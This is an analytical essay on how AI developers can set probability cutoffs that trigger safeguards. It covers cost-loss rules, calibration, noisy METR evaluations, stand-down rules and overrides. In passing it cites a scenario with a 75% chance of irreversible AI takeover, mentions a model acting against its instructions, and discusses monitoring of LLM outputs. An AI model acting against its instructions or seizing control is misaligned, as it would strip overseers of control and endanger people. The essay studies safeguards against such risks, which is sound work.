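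*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize, each counting only its share of the danger that its own speed adds. They go through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximize the companies' combined payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If only one company keeps to that limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

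Gan calls these figures illustrative. He took the 75% and the 18 months from another group's scenario and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show how strongly competition affects real companies, but it does show how a company could choose a level of risk that it would vote against if the vote bound everyone. Even the common limit leaves out losses to people outside the companies, so it isn't the limit society would prefer.

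Safeguards can also burden outsiders. If they make a model refuse legitimate questions from biologists, society's C should include the lost work, but the developer may not count it. Including it would raise society's cutoff. Still, developers probably leave out more of the harm that safeguards would prevent, which is why Abaluck wants outside regulation and Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't settle the matter. As Gan notes, it commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

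If a developer has to choose its own cutoff, it can at least publish the calculation with society's losses included. Anyone who disagrees can then dispute a particular figure, such as the 1% chance of harm.

### Waiting for a better forecast

Even when a forecast is above the cutoff, the developer should sometimes wait for the next one before acting. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss rule to cases where another forecast is expected soon. In the paper's example, the organizer of a Saturday event can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or pay more to cancel on Friday after seeing a more accurate weather forecast. The choice depends on how much the forecast is likely to change overnight, which the organizer can't tell from Thursday's forecast alone. In tests on real temperature forecasts, the paper's method led to better decisions overall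 than three simpler rules, although the best simple rule beat it in some settings.

For an AI developer, the main drawback of waiting is that the safeguards will be ready later. Suppose the forecast on day 0 is 10%, and the developer expects a 25% chance that the day-45 checkpoint will raise it to 34% and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 2%. (These average 10%, weighted by their chances, as they should if the first forecast is sound.) If the developer waits, it will build the safeguards only if the forecast rises to 34%.

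| Choice on day 0 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Build now | $60 million |
| Wait, if later safeguards would still prevent 80% of the loss | $42 million |
| Wait, if later safeguards would prevent only 40% | $76 million |

If no protection is lost by starting later, the developer should wait, even though 10% is twice its cutoff, because waiting will probably save $40 million. If half of the protection is lost, it should start now. Waiting makes sense only if the later safeguards would still prevent at least about 59% of the loss.

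How much protection is lost depends on when the crossing is likely to happen. The formula for the deadline T, which gives day 135 here, already excludes crossings that can be handled after the next forecast. A developer that uses this deadline therefore has little reason to wait once the forecast exceeds the cutoff. With a later deadline, such as day 180, the forecast probability includes some of those crossings.

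The calculation also assumes that the lead time is known. If a safeguard depends on research that nobody has done yet, 90 days is a guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which the most capable model is about 57 times as dangerous as the proposed limit allows. Gan calculates that a company would need at least 17.2 months to develop enough protection, even if it used all its computing power for safety research. If that research were 57% as productive as he assumes, it would take 30 months, the most that the scenario allows. A developer that might be this wrong about its lead time should be reluctant to use any of it waiting.

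Delaying the model has the opposite effect from delaying the safeguards. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The firm cannot reverse its steps, so going slower preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives. They prove that a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives society the best worst-case outcome. This holds even if the firm ignores some of the harm and knows things that the regulator doesn't.

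The theorem doesn't give the probability that should trigger a tighter cap, and it assumes that the regulator can observe and limit the scale of the technology. But it supports slowing a training run as an intermediate response. A slower run lets the developer get a better forecast and still have time to build safeguards.

### A separate cutoff for each response

The developer has options between doing nothing and doing everything. Each response has its own cutoff because it has its own cost and prevents its own share of the loss. In this invented example, L is $1 billion, and each row assumes that the responses above it are already in place.

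| Response | Extra cost | Extra share of the loss prevented | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 15 days instead of every 45 | $1 million | 5% | 2% |
| Build the 90-day safeguards | $40 million | 80% | 5% |
| Tighten security around the training run | $20 million | 10% | 20% |
| Pause training for two weeks | $30 million | 4% | 75% |

The 9% forecast now leads to more frequent tests and early safeguards. The 34% forecast adds tighter security, and the 81% forecast adds a pause. The tests come first and require few resources. If the developer relies on an observed trigger, more frequent testing reduces the longest possible unprotected gap from 135 days to 105. It also improves the next forecast.

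A response's cutoff depends on how much harm is left for it to prevent, as well as on its cost. The extra security costs half as much as the safeguards, but its cutoff is four times as high because the safeguards have already prevented most of the harm. The pause looks like poor value for the same reason, because it comes last on the list. If the safeguards weren't ready, a two-week pause that could prevent 60% of the loss would also have a cutoff of 5%. The commitment should therefore state the order of the responses and what happens if one is late.

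Many other industries use two risk levels, according to Koessler and colleagues. Risks above the higher level are unacceptable. Risks between the two must be made "as low as reasonably practicable", which means operators must keep reducing them until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics call that standard vague. A developer could use a similar zone in a more limited way, for instance by requiring a written explanation for any decision not to build when the forecast is between 2% and 5%.

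Using several cutoffs, each triggering part of the response, also gives a developer less reason to manipulate its forecast. With a single cutoff at 5%, changing a forecast from 5.1% to 4.9% lets the developer avoid the entire response. With several cutoffs, it would have to lower the forecast much further to do so.

### Correcting for poor calibration

The cost-loss rule works only if the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. If they happen 15% of the time, a developer that waits for a forecast of 5% will act far too late.

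Weather forecasters correct miscalibrated forecasts by relabelling them to match the record, as Richardson describes. They use how often the event happens after a given forecast, which may differ from the forecast taken "at face value", as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) puts it. Suppose the odds of a crossing have historically been three times as high as a developer's procedure indicated. A forecast of 2% has odds of about 0.020, which the correction raises to 0.061, or a probability of 5.8%. If the cutoff is 5%, the developer should act. Lowering the cutoff to 1.7% and leaving the forecasts alone would give the same result. Either way, the developer has to register the correction before making the forecast. Otherwise, it could choose the correction to get the answer it wants.

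A developer has almost no record from which to work out the correction. If it makes one independent forecast for each of 20 training runs and never sees a crossing, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, using a 95% confidence limit. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 185 independent forecasts to distinguish a true rate of 10% from a forecast rate of 5%, which would take more than 90 years at two runs a year. A developer's models can first cross a given threshold only once, so even this record would have to combine forecasts for different thresholds.

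A developer can also test calibration on more frequent events, as Abaluck proposes for his AI forecasters. For each of 50 benchmarks, the developer could use its procedure to set a score that the next model has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the model exceeds 10 of these scores, the procedure probably underestimates the chance of high scores. But one unexpectedly good model might exceed many of them for the same reason, so 50 benchmarks provide far fewer than 50 independent tests. A procedure can also be well calibrated on benchmarks and still fail to predict a dangerous capability.

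Without a usable record, the developer can still adjust for possible miscalibration. Suppose it thinks its forecasts are equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor of three in the odds. A forecast of 2% could then mean a probability of either 5.8% or 0.7%, which average 3.2%. At low probabilities, doubts about calibration raise the effective probability because there is more room for error above the forecast than below it. With a target of 5%, this developer should act when its uncorrected forecast reaches about 3.2%.

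### Several thresholds at once

Most frameworks cover more than one dangerous capability. If a model has an independent 4% chance of crossing each of four thresholds, the chance that it crosses at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. A developer that applies a 5% cutoff to each forecast separately would not act on any of them.

The developer's decision depends on whether one set of safeguards can cover several thresholds. Suppose each unprotected crossing has an expected loss of $1 billion. If every threshold needs its own $40 million set, each set prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $32 million, and isn't worth building. If a single $40 million set covers all four thresholds, it prevents an expected loss of $128 million and is worth building. Strong security for the model's weights could be one such safeguard, since anyone who steals the weights gets all the model's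 capabilities.

For a shared response, the rule becomes C < e(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …), which adds up the expected losses. This is better than using the chance of at least one crossing, because the losses may differ in size and a model that crosses one threshold may well cross the others. If all four crossings always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 4%, but a model that crossed one threshold would cross all four. The total expected loss doesn't depend on how closely the risks are related, so the developer can use the sum without knowing that.

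To limit the overall chance of a crossing instead, a regulator needs a lower cutoff for each threshold. Four independent risks must each stay below about 1.3% to keep the total below 5%. Koessler and colleagues note that the US rocket launch industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged.

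Risk also accumulates across companies and over time. If three developers each accept a 5% chance of crossing a threshold, the chance that at least one crosses is 14%, assuming independence. A hazard of 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year. A cutoff therefore has little meaning unless the commitment states which thresholds, models and period it covers.

### Arguments over numerical cutoffs

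Koessler and colleagues warn that companies subject to a numerical limit on harm can exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility." The Frontier Model Forum says that aviation regulators can set such limits because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for AI catastrophes.

Forecasts of crossings avoid part of this problem, since an evaluation can show whether a crossing happened. Choosing the cutoff doesn't avoid it, because to calculate L the developer still has to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe, the same estimates that Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable. Under a forecast-triggered commitment, the developer makes these estimates when it chooses the cutoff instead of when it decides about each model. This is an improvement, because the developer makes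 them once, before it knows what they will require it to give up in a particular case, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

Other industries haven't found a reliable way to choose a cutoff either. Koessler and colleagues report that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically analyzed costs and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

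The numbers people have proposed for AI are mostly limits on harm, and they are much higher. Abaluck writes that regulators must act immediately if the risk of extinction within a year exceeds 10%. He offers this as a clear case of unacceptable risk, says that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown, and leaves the choice of cutoff to separate analysis. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a more specific example, a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

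That 1% comes from what the project thinks the US could achieve. For illustration, the project assumes that rapid AI development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, this works out at roughly 1% a month each (exactly 1% a month for 18 months would give a total of 42%). The project calls this limit "enormously high" compared with aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour. It also warns that the assessments would be subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors.

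The cutoff for crossings equals the limit on harm divided by the chance that an unprotected crossing leads to that harm. If that chance is 10% over the period in question, a 1% limit on harm gives a 10% cutoff. Abaluck's 10% limit would give a cutoff of 100%, which no forecast could exceed. A limit on extinction that sounds cautious can therefore produce a useless cutoff for crossings.

Precautionary wording, such as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" in the Astra case, avoids numbers. It works reasonably well for a model that testers can examine, but badly for a forecast, because nobody can rule out that a future model will cross a threshold. Taken literally, the wording would trigger the commitment before every run, which is sensible only for responses with a very low C, where the cutoff is close to zero. If people read the wording less literally, they apply a cutoff without stating it, as happened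 with Astra.

A cutoff can be useful even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, made this point in comments on a draft California report on AI policy, noting that governments set speed limits even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary. The same reasoning applies to choosing 5% over 6%. By design, acting and not acting have similar expected costs near the cutoff. At a forecast of 5.1%, for example, acting saves an expected $0.8 million.

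The comparison to a speed limit is a weaker answer to someone who objects that the right number could be 0.5% or 50%. Applying the formula carefully won't remove that uncertainty. But a developer that writes "likely" instead of a number is just as uncertain, and outsiders can't see which losses it assumed or whether it counted only its own. The case for a number is strongest when the response takes few resources, because a wrong cutoff then wastes little. For a more demanding response, such as a long pause, the cutoff could instead require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, who would then decide what to do, as Koessler and colleagues suggest for limits on harm.

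LawAI also expects regulators to update their numbers as the technology changes. A developer will need to do the same when it learns more about costs and losses. It should change the cutoff only for runs that haven't started, and before it makes the first forecast for them. Otherwise it could see a 9% forecast and then raise the cutoff to 10%.

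## Handling forecasts that are revised during training

The cutoff stays fixed during a training run, but the hypothetical developer makes a new forecast on days 0, 45, 90 and 135. Suppose it announces on day 90 that its forecast has fallen from 9% to 3%. The latest checkpoint may have scored badly, giving the same procedure new data. The developer may have amended the procedure, for instance to correct an error in the code. Or its managers may have overridden the procedure because they thought 9% was too high. New data should change the forecast without restriction. Amendments need safeguards against abuse, because the developer can usually work out which version it would prefer. Overrides need even stricter safeguards.

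### What new data should do to a forecast

A good forecast of a fixed event, such as a crossing by day 180, has no predictable drift. If the developer expects its 10% forecast to average 15% after the next evaluation, it already has reason to believe 15% and should say so now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale:

*average of the possible next forecasts = present forecast*

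The forecast can still fall most of the time. In the earlier example of a 0.3% daily chance of crossing, the forecast for day 180 drops from 42% to 24% by day 90 if the model hasn't crossed. But the model has a 24% chance of crossing by then, which would take the forecast to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 42%.

This property limits how often a commitment can fire. Suppose the forecast starts at p₀, below the cutoff c, and let q be the chance that it ever reaches c. Imagine that the developer stops forecasting the first time this happens, or at the end of the run if it never does. Stopping by this rule doesn't change the average, so the last forecast still averages p₀. It is at least c in a share q of runs and at least zero in the rest. Therefore p₀ ≥ qc, or

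*q ≤ p₀/c*

If the forecast starts at 1% and the developer uses the 5% cutoff from its cost-loss calculation, the commitment fires in at most 20% of runs. If the forecast moves in steps too small to jump over the cutoff, it fires in exactly 20%. The forecast is then 5% at every firing, so a crossing follows 5% of firings, which is 1% of all runs. The other firings, in 19% of all runs, are false alarms. The commitment doesn't miss any crossings, because the forecast has to pass 5% on its way to 100%.

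A forecast of 1% on day 0 leaves up to a one-in-five chance of a $40 million bill, which may annoy managers who heard only "1%". The commitment is still working as intended, because the safeguards break even at a forecast of 5%, however low the forecast started and however often the developer has checked it. Anyone who finds 19 false alarms for each crossing excessive should dispute the cost and loss estimates that produced the 5% cutoff. The bound also helps with budgeting, since it puts the commitment's expected cost, as of day 0, at no more than $8 million.

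A very low rate of false alarms can be a bad sign. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. An observer's confidence in him rises slightly with each quiet day and drops to zero if he makes one. A dangerous capability could arrive just as abruptly. If the forecast stays near 1% until an evaluation reveals a crossing, it then jumps to 100%. The commitment takes effect in only 1% of runs and never because of a false alarm, but it always takes effect too late, with 90 days of building still to do.

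Most runs would probably fall between these extremes. The share of runs in which the commitment fires is p₀ divided by the average forecast at the moment of firing. If that average is 20%, the commitment fires in 5% of runs, and a crossing follows in one in five of those. The developer can reduce the jumps by testing more often, but only if the capability grows gradually.

The bound doesn't hold for rolling deadlines, because each forecast then concerns a different event. Suppose each forecast covers the next 135 days, and the time horizon doubles every 196.5 days, exactly as the developer expects. With an error of 0.5 doublings, the forecasts are:

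| Day of forecast | Period covered | P(crossing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Days 0 to 135 | 4% |
| 45 | Days 45 to 180 | 9% |
| 90 | Days 90 to 225 | 19% |
| 135 | Days 135 to 270 | 34% |

The forecast rises because the model gets closer to 12 hours while the period stays the same length. Under the bound, a commitment with a 30% cutoff would fire in at most 12% of runs, but here it fires on day 135 in a run without surprises. A developer that uses a rolling deadline should therefore apply the bound, and the other checks in this section, to the fixed-deadline forecasts it keeps for scoring.

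### Noise and repeated looks

The martingale result assumes that the forecast changes only in response to real information, but a procedure that takes each new test score at face value will also respond to chance. In January 2026, METR compared two pieces of evaluation software by running the same models on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes with one and 164 minutes with the other. METR found statistically significant differences in scores for two of the five models it compared, but not for Sonnet 4.5, so much of this gap may be luck. The gap is 0.43 doublings, which would be enough to raise the hypothetical developer's forecast from 2% to about 12%.

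The measurements are noisier near the top of the test. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Repeated forecasts make this a bigger problem. Suppose the developer makes 12 forecasts during the run, one every 15 days, and each has a 2% chance of crossing the cutoff because of noise alone. If the errors are independent, the chance that noise pushes at least one forecast over the cutoff is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%.

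That is close to the 20% in the martingale example, but these firings are much less useful. When forecasts are calibrated, a crossing follows 5% of the firings, because the forecast has risen for good reason. A spurious firing gives no information about danger, so if the chance of a crossing was 1% beforehand, it is still 1%, and the developer spends $40 million to prevent an expected $8 million of harm.

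The table compares remedies for this case. For the last two rows, it assumes normally distributed noise.

| Remedy | Chance of a spurious firing | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a look every 15 days | 21.5% | None |
| Look only on four fixed dates, 45 days apart | 7.8% | Up to 30 days |
| Require two consecutive readings over the cutoff | 0.4% | At least 15 days |
| Average the last three readings | About 0.2% | 15 days for a rise from 2% to 8%, none for a rise from 2% to 34% |
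| Make each look stricter, for a 2% chance overall | 2% | About 34 days |

The declared procedure already fixes the dates, but fewer looks mean that the developer notices real changes later.

Requiring two readings has a similar drawback, since noise can hide a real rise as well as create a false one. If a dangerous model tests above the cutoff 80% of the time, the developer needs an average of 1.25 tests to get one such reading but 2.8 to get two in a row, which adds about 23 days. The 0.4% figure is also optimistic. The developer would probably use the same tasks each time, so if they happen to suit its model, both readings will be too high. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

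Averaging successive forecasts works well against noise, but it makes the reported forecast drift predictably. After a real rise from 2% to 8%, a three-reading average goes to 4%, then 6%, then 8%. A better approach would be to average the test scores inside the forecasting procedure, giving noisy ones less weight. The resulting probability would already allow for the noise, and if the developer did this perfectly, there would be no spurious firings left to correct.

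The stricter line in the last row is a simple version of the corrections that statisticians use for repeated tests. It keeps the overall chance of a spurious firing at 2% by allowing each look only a 0.17% chance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the measured time horizon must be 0.26 doublings higher before the commitment fires. A time horizon that doubles every 130.8 days takes 34 days to grow that much. This correction makes sense for noise but not for real information, because a calibrated 5% forecast justifies the safeguards as much on the twelfth look as on the first.

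More elaborate sequential tests accumulate evidence from one look to the next. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tried them on the related problem of monitoring a language model's output and raising an alarm if it seems wrong or harmful. They count a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe output, which is also the right way to count false alarms over a whole training run. On mathematics problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong answers than a fixed cutoff on a safety score, but much later. The fixed cutoff flagged the wrong answers it caught about halfway through on average.

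Schirmer and colleagues set that line using examples already known to be safe or unsafe. Their formula for controlling false alarms on average requires at least 19 safe examples for a 5% limit, even if none of them raised an alarm. They had plenty of text, but for an AI developer each example is a complete training run, so collecting 19 at two runs a year would take more than nine years.

The hypothetical developer could instead test again as soon as one reading exceeds the cutoff. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, so this could be about as quick as waiting for the next scheduled look, or quicker. Meanwhile, the developer could start the parts of the safeguards that cost little. It could also skip the second test if the first forecast is far above the cutoff, say over 20%. Whatever rule it chooses, it should add the extra days to T, the deadline in the forecast, so the safeguards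 are still ready in time.

Waiting for confirmation delays a developer's response even when the first reading really is noisy. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, she called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative", although she didn't take the 12 hours literally. On May 8, METR added Mythos Preview to its public results, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A developer that relied on those results and insisted on a second high reading could have waited 11 weeks, which is more than half the time it needs to build its safeguards.

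### Checking whether forecasts move too much or too little

Augenblick and Rabin offer a way to check a series of forecasts without knowing what the right forecasts would have been. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and zero once the outcome is known. When a forecast changes from p to p′, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). If the forecast has no predictable drift, p − p′ averages zero, so on average the squared movement equals the fall in uncertainty. Since uncertainty ends at zero, the total squared movement, including the last step to 0% or 100%, has an expected value of

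*p₀(1 − p₀)*

If a forecast starts at 10% and is revised rationally until the outcome is known, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.09 on average. Individual runs will differ, but if the average over many runs is much higher, the forecasts are erratic, and if it is much lower, they are sluggish.

Suppose the chance of a crossing is 50% at the start, and a checkpoint evaluation halfway through should move it to either 90% or 10%. The table shows how four forecasters might respond to the same evidence.

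| Forecaster | Forecast after good or bad results | Average total squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Responds correctly | 90% or 10% | 0.25 |
| Overreacts | 99% or 1% | 0.34 |
| Underreacts | 70% or 30% | 0.17 |
| Ignores the evaluation | 50% | 0.25 |

The check identifies the forecasters who overreact and underreact, but not the one who ignores the evaluation, because her forecasts are consistent with no evidence having arrived until the end. The check therefore can't show whether a developer overlooked an important result, and it can't replace a comparison between forecasts and outcomes.

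It does detect noisy refitting. If random errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each of 12 forecasts, they add about 0.06 to the expected movement. For a forecast that starts at 10%, this raises the total from 0.09 to about 0.15.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the check to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. Forecasts from an algorithm that predicted baseball games moved slightly too little. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved close to the expected amount after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

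The errors may also depend on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If a panel forecasting crossings did the same, it would raise unnecessary alarms over routine checkpoint results and respond too little to a dramatic one. A developer that uses human forecasters therefore has a reason to check their responses to ordinary and surprising results separately.

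One training run can prove very little about whether forecasts were revised rationally. Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 34%, 12% and 40%, and no crossing follows. The total squared movement is 0.34, nearly four times the expected value, but under Augenblick and Rabin's bound for a single series, it would have to exceed 1.64 to reject the forecasts with 95% confidence. A series that moves too little is even harder to reject. In their example of a politician, an observer who reasons perfectly can become more confident in tiny steps until he wins, which produces very little total squared movement.

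For their main test, which pools many series, they recommend a total movement of at least 3. The hypothetical developer's expected movement is 0.09 per run, so it needs about 34 runs, or 17 years at two runs a year. If its forecasts start at 1%, it needs about 300 runs. Benchmark questions with a starting forecast near 50% are much more informative, with an expected movement of 0.25 each. Twelve of them would be enough if they were independent, but forecasts about the same model usually aren't.

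### When to stand down

A forecast that triggered the commitment may later fall below the cutoff, and the developer needs to decide in advance what happens then. If the cutoff is 5%, for example, a developer that simply follows it will start work when the forecast is 6%, stop when it falls to 4% and start again when it returns to 6%, causing delay and waste.

The simplest alternative is never to reverse a safeguard once a forecast has triggered it. This suits safeguards that are nearly finished or that the next model will need anyway. It is a bad rule for a pause, since a developer that stopped training permanently at every 5% forecast would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. Few companies would sign such a commitment, and one that did would have a strong incentive to keep its forecasts low.

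Another option is to set a lower cutoff for standing down than for starting. The cost-loss rule supports this, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. Once the hypothetical developer has spent half of its $40 million, finishing costs another $20 million, which is worthwhile if the forecast is above 20/800, or 2.5%. Once it has spent three-quarters, finishing is worthwhile if the forecast is above 1.25%. Both cutoffs assume that the finished safeguards would still prevent 80% of the loss.

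A lower release cutoff prevents most of the switching back and forth, but it is easy to underestimate the risk that a model crosses after the developer stands down. Suppose the commitment fires at 5%, the developer stands down at 2%, and the forecast moves in small steps. Let r be the chance that the forecast falls to 2% before the outcome is known. In the remaining cases the model crosses, so the martingale property gives 5 = 2r + 100(1 − r), and r is about 97%. The model still crosses in 2% of the runs where the developer stands down. For every 100 firings, about 1.9 of the 5 expected crossings therefore happen after a stand-down, or 39%.

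The commitment would take effect again when the forecast rose back through 5%, but the developer would have lost time and might have reassigned the people building the safeguards. With a release cutoff of 1%, 19% of crossings come after a stand-down. With a cutoff of 0.5%, about 10% do.

A third option is to require forecasts to stay lower for a fixed period before a pause ends, as Abaluck does, though he doesn't specify how long. This protects against a single forecast that is too low. If noise has a 10% chance of making a dangerous model look safe on each test, the chance that this happens twice in a row is 1%, provided that the errors are independent.

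However, a fixed period can leave the hypothetical developer no chance to call off its work on safeguards. If the commitment is triggered on day 45 and the developer needs two low forecasts before it can stop, it can't do so before day 135, when the safeguards will be finished anyway. The rule matters more for responses that remain burdensome while they are in force, such as a pause or restrictions on who can use the model.

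The choice of deadline also matters during a pause. In the example of a 0.3% daily chance, a 45-day pause that starts on day 90 would cut the forecast for a fixed deadline from 24% to 13%, although the developer has learned nothing and made nothing safer. A rolling deadline, or one that depends on the amount of training, avoids this.

A reasonable combination would be to finish safeguards that are more than half built, regardless of later forecasts, and to lift more burdensome measures after two consecutive forecasts below a release cutoff of 1% or 2%. An observed crossing should cancel any stand-down immediately.

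### When the procedure changes

METR's correction of March 3, 2026 is a good test for any rule on amendments, because it was justified and it lowered the results. METR's program should have chosen the curve that best explained each model's successes and failures, but it also penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to reduce the time horizon at 50% success for weak models and increase it for strong ones. METR made the penalty too small to matter, and the figures for recent models fell by up to 20%.

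Suppose the hypothetical developer's starting figure of 4 hours came from the old program, and the correction cuts it by the full 20%, to 3.2 hours. On the slowest trend line, the forecast for day 180 falls from 9% to 2.4%. The developer had to build the safeguards under the old version but doesn't have to under the new one, even though the model hasn't changed.

Ignoring a correction like this would be wrong, but letting the developer apply it alone would also be risky. METR's review covers many other changes that a reasonable analyst could make, and most of them lower the 50% time horizons of recent models. One change adjusts for errors in the human completion times that define the length of each task. Where nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR relies on an estimate, and it calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. This adjustment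 reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes if the analyst also excludes publicly available tasks.

METR warns against relying on the adjusted figures, but each step has a respectable argument behind it, and together they more than halve the time horizon. A developer that could adopt such changes during a run would rarely be short of a good reason for a lower forecast. (It would have a harder time with the time horizon at 80% success, which many of the same changes increase.)

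One possible rule is to run the old and new versions together and follow the stricter one until an outside reviewer approves the change. The developer could adopt stricter methods immediately but would have to wait for approval to use more lenient ones. For the March correction, the 9% forecast would still count and the work would continue. If the review took 30 days, the developer might spend about $13 million on safeguards it turned out not to need.

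METR's January change would have had the opposite effect. The new tasks raised the forecast based on models since 2023 from 16% to 34%. In the hypothetical developer's list of responses, the cutoff for tighter security is 20%, so the developer would have had to start tightening security immediately, without waiting for a review.

The reviewer should distinguish between errors and choices. METR's penalty was an error, since there was no good reason to flatten the curves. A reviewer could approve removing it mid-run. Whether to exclude publicly available tasks is a choice between two defensible methods. Even if the reviewer prefers the new method, the change should wait until the next run. The developer could also withhold the two forecasts from the reviewer, who would then have to judge the change on its merits. This wouldn't always work, because an expert can often guess which way a change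 will move the result.

The developer should also declare whether its written description or its archived code takes priority if the two conflict. If the description calls for the best-fitting curve but the code adds a penalty, each side in a dispute could claim to be following the declared procedure. Giving the description priority would let the developer correct the code, but the original result would be easier to reproduce if the code took priority.

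The developer should obey the stricter version only temporarily. When two versions are equally good, the higher forecast will on average be too high, and this bias grows with each version the developer has to keep. In 2026 alone, METR changed its tasks in January, corrected its program in March and published a further update in November. Once the reviewer approves a new version, the developer should therefore drop the old one, and the reviewer should have a deadline for deciding. If the reviewer misses it, the stricter forecast should stay in force, which gives the developer a reason to supply whatever the reviewer needs.

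The November update is a harder case. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

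A developer could cite this update as a reason to include open-ended tasks in its own test, and its forecast would probably fall. The new test might be closer to real work, but "12 hours" would then describe a different ability, so the developer would need to reconsider the capability threshold as well as the forecast. The developer could still run the old test alongside the new one for a threshold of 12 hours, but not for one of 40 hours, since METR considers the old tasks unreliable above 16 hours. If the old test can no longer produce a forecast, the developer could treat that forecast as missing data, which triggers the commitment under its declared procedure.

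These restrictions apply only after the first forecast for a run. Before that, the developer can change the procedure as long as it registers and publishes the new version.

### Overrides

In an override, the developer accepts that the procedure produced a certain forecast but doesn't do what the commitment requires. There can be good reasons for this. For example, a programming mistake might produce a forecast of 99% for a small model that can barely write code, and the developer shouldn't have to spend $40 million while it waits for a reviewer. But a general right to override would make the forecast advisory.

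OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has released a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to support that claim.

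The argument for such a clause is that safeguards against misuse prevent less harm when attackers can use another model. Suppose that after a rival's release, the hypothetical developer's safeguards would prevent only 20% of the expected loss instead of 80%. The cost-loss rule then gives a cutoff of 40/(0.2 × 1,000), or 20%. A forecast of 9% would no longer justify the safeguards, but one of 34% still would.

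The clause is stricter than a general right to override because it requires an actual release, not just an expectation that rivals will behave badly, and because OpenAI can't use it in secret. But OpenAI itself assesses the effect on overall risk, and keeping its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. If several companies had the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards to just above that company's level. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company could conclude that its own reduction made little difference.

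The argument is also much weaker for some dangers than for others. A rival's unprotected model may give attackers the same help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't make the developer's own model less likely to act against its instructions, so safeguards against that danger are as useful as before. OpenAI's clause applies to a whole capability area and doesn't distinguish between these dangers.

A developer could get most of the same flexibility without an override. For example, it could declare in advance that if an outside body confirms that a rival has released an unprotected model, the cutoff for misuse safeguards will rise from 5% to 20% and all other cutoffs will stay the same. Everyone would then know how much the commitment could weaken, and nobody would have to decide this under commercial pressure.

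For events that nobody foresaw, the rule can make it easier to add safeguards than to relax them. The developer should always be free to add safeguards when the forecast is below the cutoff, for example if its researchers have seen something that the procedure doesn't measure. It should be allowed to do less than the commitment requires only if a named executive gives a written reason and someone outside the company agrees. That permission should expire at the next scheduled forecast unless they both renew it.

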